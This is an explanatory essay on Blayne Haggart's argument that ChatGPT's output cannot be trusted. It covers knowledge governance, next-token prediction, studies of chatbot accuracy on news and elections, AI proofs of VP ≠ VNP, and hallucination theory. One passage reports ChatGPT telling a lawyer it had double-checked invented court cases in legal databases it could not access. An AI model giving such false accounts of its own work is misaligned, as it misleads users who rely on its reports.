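# Blayne Haggart on ChatGPT, trust and AI hype

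## Blayne Haggart, the essays and the ideas behind them

Blayne Haggart is a Canadian political scientist, a professor at Brock University in St. Catharines, Ontario, and a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo. Haggart studies the political economy of knowledge, which covers copyright, patents, data, the internet and who sets the rules for them. Since January 2023 Haggart has also written opinion essays about generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in large collections of material. Haggart argues in these essays that nobody should trust a chatbot's text as they would a reporter's or a scholar's, that enthusiasts oversell the technology, and that private companies hold too much power over what the public knows.

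Before completing a doctorate at Carleton University in Ottawa, Haggart worked as a reporter and editor, and as an economist in the Library of Parliament's non-partisan research service, according to the Balsillie School's profile *Blayne Haggart*. A first book, *Copyfight* (2014), dealt with the global politics of digital copyright reform. The second, *The New Knowledge* (2023), is a collaboration with Natasha Tusikov of York University in Toronto, who studies crime, technology and regulation, and it contains most of the theory behind the AI essays. Tusikov also co-wrote three of the six essays that bear on AI:

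- January 2023, *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for general readers: in *Blayne Haggart discusses concerns about new ChatGPT chatbot*, as Brock's news site titled its repost, Haggart asks why anyone should trust ChatGPT's output and answers that readers have no way to check it.
- August 2023, *The Conversation*, with Tusikov: in *Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov discuss digital policy and government's public-consultation record* (2023), the two fault Ottawa for a brief, invitation-only consultation on a voluntary code for generative AI.
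- September 2023, *The Globe and Mail*: in a piece that Brock excerpted as *Blayne Haggart discusses importance of student essays in post-secondary* (2023), Haggart defends the unloved student essay and asks what universities lose when they sideline it.
- June 2024, *The Conversation*: in *Blayne Haggart discusses pitfalls of using AI to power Google search* (2024), Haggart blames advertising revenue and a mistaken idea of knowledge for the decline of Google's search engine, which had just begun to show AI-written answers.
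- November 2025, *Policy Options*, a Canadian policy magazine, with Tusikov: in "What the Canadian government is missing on AI", the two warn Ottawa against depending on American technology companies, and write of generative AI that "its outputs can never be trusted".
- July 2026, *Policy Options*, with Tusikov: in "Canada can't regulate Big Tech by trusting Big Tech", they criticise Bill C-34, a proposed law that mainly concerns social media but also covers chatbots, for relying on companies to police themselves.

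These are all short pieces for a general audience, and Haggart mostly asserts their premises instead of arguing for them. But Haggart says the first essay's verdict on ChatGPT is "based on my work on the political economy of knowledge governance".

### Knowledge governance

Knowledge governance means the rules, institutions and powers that decide what counts as knowledge, who may use it and who profits from it. Haggart and Tusikov (2023), in *The New Knowledge*, introduce the subject through a failed property development. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a quasi-government agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a Google company, to plan a "smart" neighbourhood on Quayside, 12 acres of industrial land by the lake. At a town hall two weeks later the partners talked about self-driving cars and heated sidewalks. They said much less about who would control the data that the neighbourhood's sensors collected,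 or who would own the resulting intellectual property. Local activists and some technology entrepreneurs pressed exactly those questions, and Sidewalk Labs gave up the project in May 2020. (Haggart and Tusikov do not credit the protesters alone. They also cite Google's changing priorities and the company's failure to secure more land.)

In a smaller example from the book, a company that made soil sensors for tractors used to earn its money by selling the sensors. It can now earn more by nearly giving them away and selling access to the data, either to the farmer or to a firm that pools data from many farms. Haggart and Tusikov generalise from cases like this to their main thesis that control over knowledge, especially data and intellectual property, has become a primary means of exercising economic and political power. They grant that knowledge always mattered, but argue that societies now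 treat creating and controlling it as an end in itself.

The thesis depends on an unusual definition of knowledge. Following the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann (*The Social Construction of Reality*, 1966), Haggart and Tusikov use "information" to mean reality as it exists whether or not anyone observes it, and "knowledge" to mean people's interpretation of that reality. A heartbeat, for example, is information. Counting the beats produces data, which is knowledge because someone chose to measure this feature of the heart and leave out others. On this account raw data cannot exist, because every dataset reflects somebody's decision about what was worth recording.

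They also conclude that rules always govern knowledge, so it is a mistake to frame a policy debate as freedom against control. The choice is between different sets of rules, each of which favours some people and some kinds of work. Their best example is hip-hop. Early records such as the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) consisted largely of snippets from other songs. Copyright law then tightened, and the communication scholar Kembrew McLeod and the legal scholar Peter DiCola later estimated that the group would have lost US$19.8 million on the album under the new rules. Musicians kept making hip-hop, but they turned to live playing or altered their samples until nobody could recognise them.

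The rest of the framework draws on three theorists. From Karl Polanyi, the political economist who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944), Haggart and Tusikov take the idea of a "fictitious commodity", something that markets treat as a product although nobody made it for sale. Polanyi's examples were land, labour and money, and he warned that a society that forgets what these things are will damage itself. Labour law, for instance, exists because workers are people as well as inputs. Haggart and Tusikov extend the idea to intellectual property, as the scholar Bob Jessop had already done, and then to data. A doctor can use a heartbeat measurement to look after a patient, but an insurer can use it to price or refuse a policy. In 2018 the American insurer John Hancock announced that it would sell life insurance only to customers who let an app track their vital signs.

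Haggart takes his account of power from Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Strange distinguished the ability to compel somebody directly from structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done", which she located in security, production, finance and knowledge. None of these four areas is always dominant, but when one becomes so, the actors based in it can remake everybody else's priorities, as financiers did from the 1980s. Haggart and Tusikov divide power over knowledge into two parts. The first is the power to regulate how people create, share and use knowledge, for instance through copyright law. The second, which they call knowledge-legitimation, is the power to decide what counts as knowledge and whom a society accepts as an expert. They consider the second part more important, and it matters most for the essays on AI.

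The third theorist, the Canadian Robert W. Cox, studied how parts of government and business with shared interests come to act together. Haggart and Tusikov call such an alliance an "information-imperium state" when its power comes from controlling knowledge. They trace it to three American developments: the push for strong intellectual property rights in trade policy from the 1970s, the commercialisation of the internet in the 1990s, and mass surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first led to the 1995 TRIPS agreement, which requires World Trade Organization members to meet minimum standards of intellectual property protection.

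In the book, Haggart and Tusikov write that countries rich in knowledge defend strong intellectual property rights and free data flows, a strategy they call "knowledge feudalism", while poorer ones try to build up and keep their own knowledge resources. They object that both strategies treat knowledge as a commodity. They propose "decommodification" instead, arguing that governments should regulate knowledge mainly so that people use it in socially beneficial ways that respect the rights of the communities it came from, much as minimum wages and maximum hours limit what an employer may do with labour.

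The evidence for such a large shift is uneven. Haggart and Tusikov cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that cross-border data flows grew 45-fold between 2005 and 2016, but that figure measures traffic, which is a poor proxy for power. Their example of General Motors is stronger evidence. In 2017 the carmaker monitored the radio listening of about 90,000 drivers in Los Angeles and Chicago because it saw data as a potential new source of revenue. Parts of the book date from early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the framework was in place before Haggart applied it to chatbots.

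### Dataism

The strongest link between the book and the AI essays is dataism, the belief that data can be interpreted without outside context. The term comes from the Dutch media scholar José van Dijck, who in 2014 described a widespread belief in "the objective quantification and potential tracking of all kinds of human behaviour" through online media. Van Dijck's definition concerned people and their social lives, but Haggart and Tusikov extend it to all data and add the assumption that the solutions to the world's problems are encoded in it. Haggart means this wider version when crediting van Dijck in 2024 with the idea that data can speak for itself.

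Dataism matters to Haggart and Tusikov because it changes who counts as an expert. Before the Enlightenment, Europeans looked to the Church for authoritative knowledge, and afterwards to science. Haggart and Tusikov argue that skill at collecting and processing data now passes for expertise in almost anything. Sidewalk Labs put the cost of its Toronto plans at C$39 billion, yet when it won the job its only completed project was a set of advertising and Wi-Fi kiosks in New York. In March 2020 President Trump announced that Google was building a national website for Covid-19 screening. Verily, a Google sister company with roots in technology and research, did the work, and by the end of the year its tool had contributed to less than 1 percent of American tests.

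Cases like these show that officials sometimes hire data companies for work outside the companies' field, but they are weaker evidence of why. The book reports that all three levels of government put intense pressure on Waterfront Toronto's board to approve the Sidewalk Labs deal. Politicians may want a famous company in town without holding any theory of knowledge.

In their book, Haggart and Tusikov call dataism anti-scientific, despite its adherents' fondness for measurement. They start from the claim that no dataset is neutral. A researcher needs a theory of how the world works to decide which facts to collect and to tell meaningful patterns from accidental ones. Dataists think they can skip this step because, with enough data and computing power, correlations will provide the explanation, a position summed up in the well-known 2008 slogan "end of theory". Haggart and Tusikov reply that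 this approach replaces an understanding of medicine or cities with a technician's ability to run the machinery.

Haggart makes the charge most bluntly in the 2024 essay, writing that for the dataist, correlations are equivalent to truth. Haggart calls this an "anti-science worldview" because it ignores two basic standards of scientific method, validity ("how do we know something is true?") and reliability ("can we replicate the ..."). Methods textbooks define these terms a little more narrowly. A measure is valid if it captures what the researcher means to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result.

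A program can be reliable without being valid, as a case from the book shows, although Haggart and Tusikov use it to make a different point. In 2015 Amazon found that its experimental hiring algorithm was marking down women's applications. The company had trained it on past applications, most of them from men. Such a program might rank the same applicants in the same order every time, which would make it reliable, and still fail to measure who would do the job well. Engineers do check correlations, usually by scoring a program on examples they held back from training, which is a kind of replication test. That test would not have exposed Amazon's problem if the held-back applications came from the same pool. So Haggart's complaint about validity seems to me stronger than his complaint about reliability, which fits the slogans of 2008 better than it fits working practice.

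### How a language model produces text

Haggart sees the same reliance on correlation in ChatGPT. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Haggart gives the example of the phrase "We finish each other's …", which the program completes with "sentence" because that is the most common continuation, whether or not anyone has observed this happening.

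Given those four words, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and treat each word as one token:

| Next word | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| sentences | 0.86 |
| thoughts | 0.06 |
| sandwiches | 0.03 |
| all other words together | 0.05 |

The program then picks one word, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text. If it always took the likeliest word it would write "sentences" every time, as Haggart's account suggests. Chatbots commonly draw at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, and with these numbers about 14 draws in 100 would produce something else. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

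$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The bar means "given". Each word's probability depends on all the text before it, so if that text described two friends sharing lunch, the table would change and "sandwiches" might well rank first.

The probabilities come from training. The program receives a stretch of real text, predicts the next token, and compares its prediction with the token that followed. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.15 if the real text continued with "sentences" and about 3.5 if it continued with "sandwiches". An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty slightly. This process is repeated over an enormous quantity of text.

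In the 2024 essay, Haggart writes that a model selects each word by how likely it is to appear in a similar phrase "in its database", but a model working on its own has no database of phrases to consult. After training, it has only its parameters, from which it can compute probabilities even for a sentence nobody has written before.

Developers have added to this basic process since 2023. ChatGPT was already trained on human ratings of its answers when it launched, and developers have since expanded this kind of training to include automatic checks of whether an answer is right. They have also connected chatbots to web search, which adds the text of retrieved pages to the text the model continues. Many current models now work through a problem at length before they answer, generating the intermediate steps token by token in the same way.

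## Why Haggart says ChatGPT's output cannot be trusted

In the January 2023 essay, Haggart used next-word prediction as the starting point for an argument about trust. Haggart does not number the steps, but they amount to this:

1. A source's authority comes from how it produces its statements, and not from the statements themselves.
2. Reporters and academics investigate, cite sources and give evidence, so other people can trace what they write back to its basis.
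3. ChatGPT produces sentences only from the statistics of which words tend to follow which.
4. Nobody can therefore verify a ChatGPT sentence by tracing it back, because the trail ends in a statistical pattern instead of an observation.
5. So nobody can trust ChatGPT's output in the same way as a reporter's or an academic's.

Haggart worries that readers see familiar-looking paragraphs and give them a credibility that human writers earned by other means. The essay contains no error rate or example of a wrong answer, but the argument does not need one because, if it is sound, it applies to ChatGPT's true sentences as much as to its false ones.

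Read strictly, the words "in the same way" leave room for trusting a chatbot in some other way, as people trust a calculator. Haggart and Tusikov dropped that qualification in their November 2025 verdict on generative AI.

When Haggart was writing, academic publishers were moving to stop authors from listing ChatGPT as a co-author, and Sciences Po in Paris and many Australian universities had banned its use. Haggart calls the academic bans "a proportionate reaction to the threat ChatGPT poses" and advises journalists and academics to be wary of the tool. Haggart says academics who let ChatGPT write even part of a column no longer rely on verified sources and are in effect making an argument from authority. They also mislead readers, who cannot tell which sentences a person wrote.

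The argument supports refusing to list ChatGPT as a co-author better than it supports banning all use. A co-author should be able to say where a claim came from, and ChatGPT could not. A ban on all use also assumes that people will not check ChatGPT's output.

In September 2023 Haggart wrote about teaching. In the opening that Brock University published, Haggart admits that student essays are boring and repetitive, and supposes that ChatGPT's engineers thought they were freeing students from the drudgery of having to "conceptualize, research and write" them. Linking this to the January essay takes a small inference. The university wants the student to do the reading and thinking, and an undergraduate essay is useful as evidence that this happened. Checking every fact in a chatbot-written essay would not show that the student had done either. The argument from process is therefore stronger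 for student essays than for journalism, whose readers mainly want the story to be true.

### Checking a claim without trusting its source

Haggart writes that ChatGPT's output "cannot be verified", but the premises only show that nobody can verify it by looking at how ChatGPT made it. People can still check it in other ways, regardless of what produced it. Someone who gets a voter registration deadline from a chatbot can compare it with the date on the state election office's website, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Haggart half concedes the point by asking, of a writer who used ChatGPT, "Did they verify it against actual sources". The question would make no sense if nobody could verify the output at all.

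This objection has limits, because checking takes work and people do not check most of what they read. They rely on trust instead, so it is reasonable to ask beforehand which sources deserve it.

Haggart also asks why experts would use ChatGPT at all. One answer is that confirming something is often much quicker than finding it. A historian who half remembers a treaty can get its name from a chatbot and confirm it in a minute. But if the chatbot outputs "no scholar has studied this treaty", the historian has to search the whole literature to confirm it, so the chatbot saves no time.

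Haggart's contrast between ChatGPT and human sources is also incomplete. Haggart grants that reporters make errors and leave things out, but says that this does not change the profession's authority, without explaining why. The most likely reason is that reporters are accountable. Editors question a story before it appears, newspapers print corrections, and a reporter who invents a source can lose the job. Readers often cannot check the evidence themselves, since news stories cite anonymous officials and opinion pieces carry few citations. Haggart's own standard for opinion pieces is that a responsible academic "will be able to point you to" the work behind them. On this view, readers rely on someone being able to produce the evidence if asked. In 2023 nobody was answerable in this way for a ChatGPT sentence. This is a better argument than the one about word statistics, and it would still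 hold if the technology improved greatly.

Instruments are a harder case for Haggart. Few people could explain how a digital thermometer works, yet they believe its reading because thermometers have proved reliable. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat beliefs formed from a chatbot as related to beliefs formed from instruments, though they stress that a chatbot differs in holding a conversation. They think that chatbots generally give accurate responses, and that users should match their trust to the system's trustworthiness. Users find this difficult because they cannot see the training data or the workings, and because the fluent, humanlike exchange encourages more trust than is warranted. In March 2023, one of the four authors asked both Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google gave the correct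 answer, 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802.

### Magnus on the reader's position

The comparison with instruments works only if a chatbot's reliability is steady enough for a user to learn it. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus doubts that it is. Magnus starts from a modest kind of trust, such as believing an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, while knowing that the site could be wrong. Magnus then asks whether anyone should trust a chatbot even that much without confirmation from elsewhere.

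Magnus argues that no single percentage could capture how reliable chatbots are. A figure for ChatGPT would not apply to Gemini, engineers change each product between uses, and the quality of an answer varies with the topic and wording of the question. Magnus instead examines five methods that people use to judge claims on unfamiliar websites, and finds problems with each.

The most obvious way to judge a claim is to ask whether its source is an authority. Magnus says a chatbot cannot be one because it produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning statements made without concern for whether they are true. Readers also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the knowledge together, but a language model learns to reproduce the language whether or not the content is right.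 Readers can still reject absurd answers as implausible, but they cannot safely accept an answer because it seems sensible, since a chatbot's confident or hesitant wording does not indicate whether it is guessing.

Another method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on topics one already knows and then trust it on others. Magnus tried this on ChatGPT in 2023 with the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a term from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked about the thesis without first raising a related topic, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs about the thesis, and these were often terrible. One answer credited the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name rules out Popper and Lewis. The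 answer about inductive risk could be quite good in the same session, so a reader who knew that topic and calibrated on it would have trusted the bad answer about the thesis.

The remaining method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little, and a reader who will consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

Haggart and Magnus both ask what the chatbot is for if the user has to check everything. Haggart concludes from how the text came about that it cannot have a reporter's kind of authority. Magnus looks at what a reader can do with the text and reaches a weaker conclusion, that the survey of methods "does not decisively prove that chatbots cannot be trusted". Magnus still says that users should have a reason for trusting a chatbot and be able to explain it. Magnus's position is easier to defend, because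 a good enough track record on a particular kind of question could provide that reason.

Magnus's examples are dated. In one, a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. A chatbot with web search can now look for such a case and link to it.

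### One claim from three sources

Links change what a reader can do. For example, an invented claim, "The council cut the library's budget by 12 percent this year", could reach the reader in three ways.

| Where the claim appears | What the reader can check | What the reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter's story in the local paper | The budget document that the story cites, the official it names, the reporter's earlier work and the paper's corrections | The reporter's notes, and what any unnamed source said |
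| A chatbot's answer without links | The claim itself, if the reader can find the budget unaided | Where the figure came from |
| A chatbot's answer with links | The linked page, and whether the figure is on it | Whether the chatbot took the figure from that page, and why it used that page and not another |

If the budget document shows a fall from $2.5 million to $2.2 million, readers can calculate the 12 percent themselves. The reporter's story leads them to that document, but the chatbot without links doesn't. Asking the chatbot for a source only produces more text by the same process, as the lawyer discovered.

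Now that ChatGPT can link to its sources, Haggart's statement that "You can't check ChatGPT's sources" is no longer true as it stands. But the reader still has to open the linked page, which may itself be wrong. The page may confirm the figure, give 12 percent as a proposal that the council later softened, or not mention the library at all.

The closest figure for how often cited pages fail to support claims comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's press release (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers. This figure is only a rough guide to the rate of failed citations, because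 it includes missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, and counts answers rather than individual claims.

The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, and in fewer than 25 percent for each of the other three products. All four run on language models that generate text in the same basic way, so that process alone should not produce such a wide gap. A good part of the sourcing problem in 2025 seems to have come from how companies built search and citation around the model, which they can change.

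An accurate citation can still mislead if the cited page is wrong. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. They found frequent errors, often because the chatbot cited a website that was wrong and appeared to be partly AI-generated. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that was not on the ballot. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI before the same elections and found, in *AI and Elections*, that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. It also found that the two products directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

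### How often the answers are wrong

The largest of the recent election tests covered seven AI products. Gardner (2026) describes its interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test. Researchers at the firm Dewey Digital put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers, with about 1.57 million citations, on 63 close races in the 2026 midterms.

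In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were out of date or contained a factual error. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of answers had at least one clear factual error.

Gardner reports that the product mattered more than the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer in 32 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

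The EBU figures for news are worse, though they come from 2025 and from a stricter test. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers with significant issues on questions about BBC news had fallen to 37 percent, from 51 percent in a BBC study in February 2025.

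The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the consistency of leading models in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked them the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented old information as current, and others presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

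These results partly support Magnus. Reliability varies with the product and the question, and even from one day to the next, so a user cannot learn it once and rely on it as with a thermometer. But an error rate does make sense for a named product on a named subject in a given month, so Magnus goes too far in saying that it would not. Such a rate goes out of date quickly, however, and few users will ever see it.

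The figures lack the human baseline that Haggart's comparison needs. The published results do not show how many errors the same judges would have found in newspaper articles or in answers from people at a county election office. An error rate of 5 percent would be poor for an encyclopedia, but perhaps not for a well-informed neighbour.

### Whether users check

People on average trust chatbots less than they trust the news, though Haggart feared they would give chatbots the credibility they give to reporters. The *Digital News Report 2026*, from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reported from it that about a fifth trust the answers they get from chatbots, while 37 percent trust the news generally, and that only 6 percent in the United Kingdom trust chatbots. Trust is higher among active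 users, 44 percent of whom trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

Links only help readers who open them. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents across six countries said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

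Two accounts of the 2026 survey give different figures for how many people regularly click through to original sources, probably because the percentages have different bases. The Decoder reports only 4 percent, while NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary from a Serbian journalists' association, gives 42 percent for people whose main news source is a chatbot. About 10 percent of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42 percent of 10 percent is roughly 4 percent of all respondents. These figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate how often they check.

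In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust score of 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, and less frequent users gave it 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others (3.06 against 3.35), but the difference was barely statistically significant. The survey cannot show whether using ChatGPT increases trust or whether students who already trust it use it more.

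These students trusted ChatGPT least for a few tasks, one of which was citations. Even so, confidence in its referencing was the strongest single correlate of overall trust in it, which Bouyzourn and Birch read as a sign of over-reliance. One postgraduate had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but lost that confidence when he started looking up the references and found that they did not exist.

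## Whether language models are only autocomplete, and whether they are overhyped

Haggart did not think engineers would soon fix faults like the invented references that the student found. In the June 2024 essay, Haggart calls language models "merely high-powered pattern recognition machines", writes that they "cannot 'reason'" and are not a form of intelligence, and expects their mistakes to continue because of how they work. In August 2023, Haggart and Tusikov had already contrasted engineers' talk of a new form of intelligence with their own description, a "pattern-matching autocomplete machine". They also called the rush of money into AI a "bubble-like investment craze".

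One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, a program could reason well and still invent references, and investors could overpay for a program that never made a mistake.

### What "autocomplete" rules out

Autocomplete fairly describes how a chatbot writes, one token after another, but the description fits too many other things. Any process that produces text, whatever goes on inside it, makes some texts more probable than others. The product formula splits a passage's probability into one probability for each next word, whether a novelist or ChatGPT wrote the passage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

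The limits of a language model depend on how well it predicts, not on whether people call it autocomplete. Predicting the next line of a correct proof, for example, may require working out the proof.

Describing what models do as "pattern recognition" has a similar problem. If the term means reproducing combinations of words that people have already written, a model that solved a previously unsolved problem would be evidence against the description. If it covers any regularity, including the rules of logic, no evidence could count against the description, but it also wouldn't imply that models lack anything.

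### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

The claim that models cannot reason is easier to test, because it implies that they should fail at unsolved problems that need a long chain of valid steps. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released a second AI proof a few hours later.

The conjecture concerns two calculations on a matrix, a square table of numbers. Both start by picking one entry from each row, no two in the same column, and multiplying the picked entries together. The permanent adds up these products for every possible way of picking. The determinant, which many people meet at school, gives half of them a minus sign first:

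$$\mathrm{PERM}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DET}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} (-1)^{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is one way of picking, and $(-1)^{\sigma}$ is its sign. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates that the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. The determinant of a 20-by-20 matrix is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut called Gaussian elimination finds it in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

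Valiant conjectured that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. An algebraic circuit is a calculation that uses only addition and multiplication and can reuse its intermediate results. Its size is polynomial if the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, defines the classes VP and VNP. Roughly, VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many terms, each of which such a circuit can compute. Valiant had shown that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so proving his conjecture would separate the two classes.

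Anthropic's proof shows that for large $n$ a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many operations, where $c$ is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2:

$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the number eventually exceeds every fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

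According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases, settling one with an argument about rank and the other by diagonalization, an old technique that builds an object differing from every item on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a well-known programme mathematicians had for this question. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

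According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a formal version of roughly 73,000 lines, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. The formal version is for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify both proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Fourteen months earlier, Aaronson had written that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison (2025)).

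The claim that language models "cannot reason" is false if it is about their performance. A proof is a chain of reasoning, and the models had no earlier proof of this conjecture to copy.

The language model had to choose promising steps, because Lean only accepts or rejects what it receives, and random text would practically never pass at a length of 73,000 lines. Rejecting bad attempts until a good one turned up therefore can't account for the reasoning. Lean matters because it lets people rely on the result without relying on the model.

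The frequent failures of models don't help Haggart's case either. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies a list of more than 3,700. A success rate like this is a good reason to check a model's work, but it would have to be zero to support "cannot".

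Haggart was writing in 2024, when models did far less, and specialists misjudged them too. In a 2022 article, Fortnow judged AI to be a long way from even filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he "failed to imagine" that it would find proofs itself within five years. Fortnow's mistake was about how far AI was from an ability, while Haggart's was to claim that language models can never do certain things, which a single counterexample refutes.

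Whether a model is a "form of intelligence" depends on the definition of intelligence. If it means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, this claim fails, as does the one about reasoning. If it also requires consciousness, the proofs are not evidence for or against the claim.

### Proof without understanding

Haggart does not say in either essay that models fail to understand. He comes closest in 2024, when he writes that they "do not, and cannot, evaluate truth claims". But readers will probably take "merely" pattern recognition to mean that models don't understand, and the proofs do much less to settle whether they do.

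In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes being in the same position himself. In 1985 his doctoral adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, after writing a different proof of it with Sophie Laplante.

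A person can follow every step of a proof without understanding it, and perhaps a model can write one without understanding it too. Sipser's question suggests a way to find out. Someone who understands a proof can usually say why it works, shorten it, and predict which step would fail if an assumption changed. Researchers can ask a model to do the same. If it proved a theorem but failed these tests, that would give Haggart's view real support. If it passed, the only remaining objection would be that understanding is something beyond anything a model can do. Philosophers may want to defend that idea, but it would not help anyone predict what models will get wrong.

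### Why models still make things up

Haggart's prediction that errors will persist has held up better. The 2024 essay mentions Google's AI Overviews telling people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a small rock every day. Haggart attributes these errors to the "very nature of LLMs as statistical machines" and agrees with *Wired* that the product will probably always be broken. A model that reliably declined to answer when it lacked the facts would be evidence against that prediction.

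Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. They report asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

The trouble begins in pretraining, the first round of training on a large body of text. Suppose someone uses the resulting probabilities as a test, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

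$$g \geq 2m - \frac{v}{w} - d$$

Here $g$ is the share of the model's statements that are wrong, and $m$ is the share of statements that the test misclassifies when half are valid and half are random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements, $v$, divided by the number of possible errors, $w$. It is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $d$, measures a kind of miscalibration that the researchers expect to be small after pretraining. So if the test misclassifies 10 percent of birthday statements, the model will get birthdays wrong at least about 20 percent of the time.

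Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

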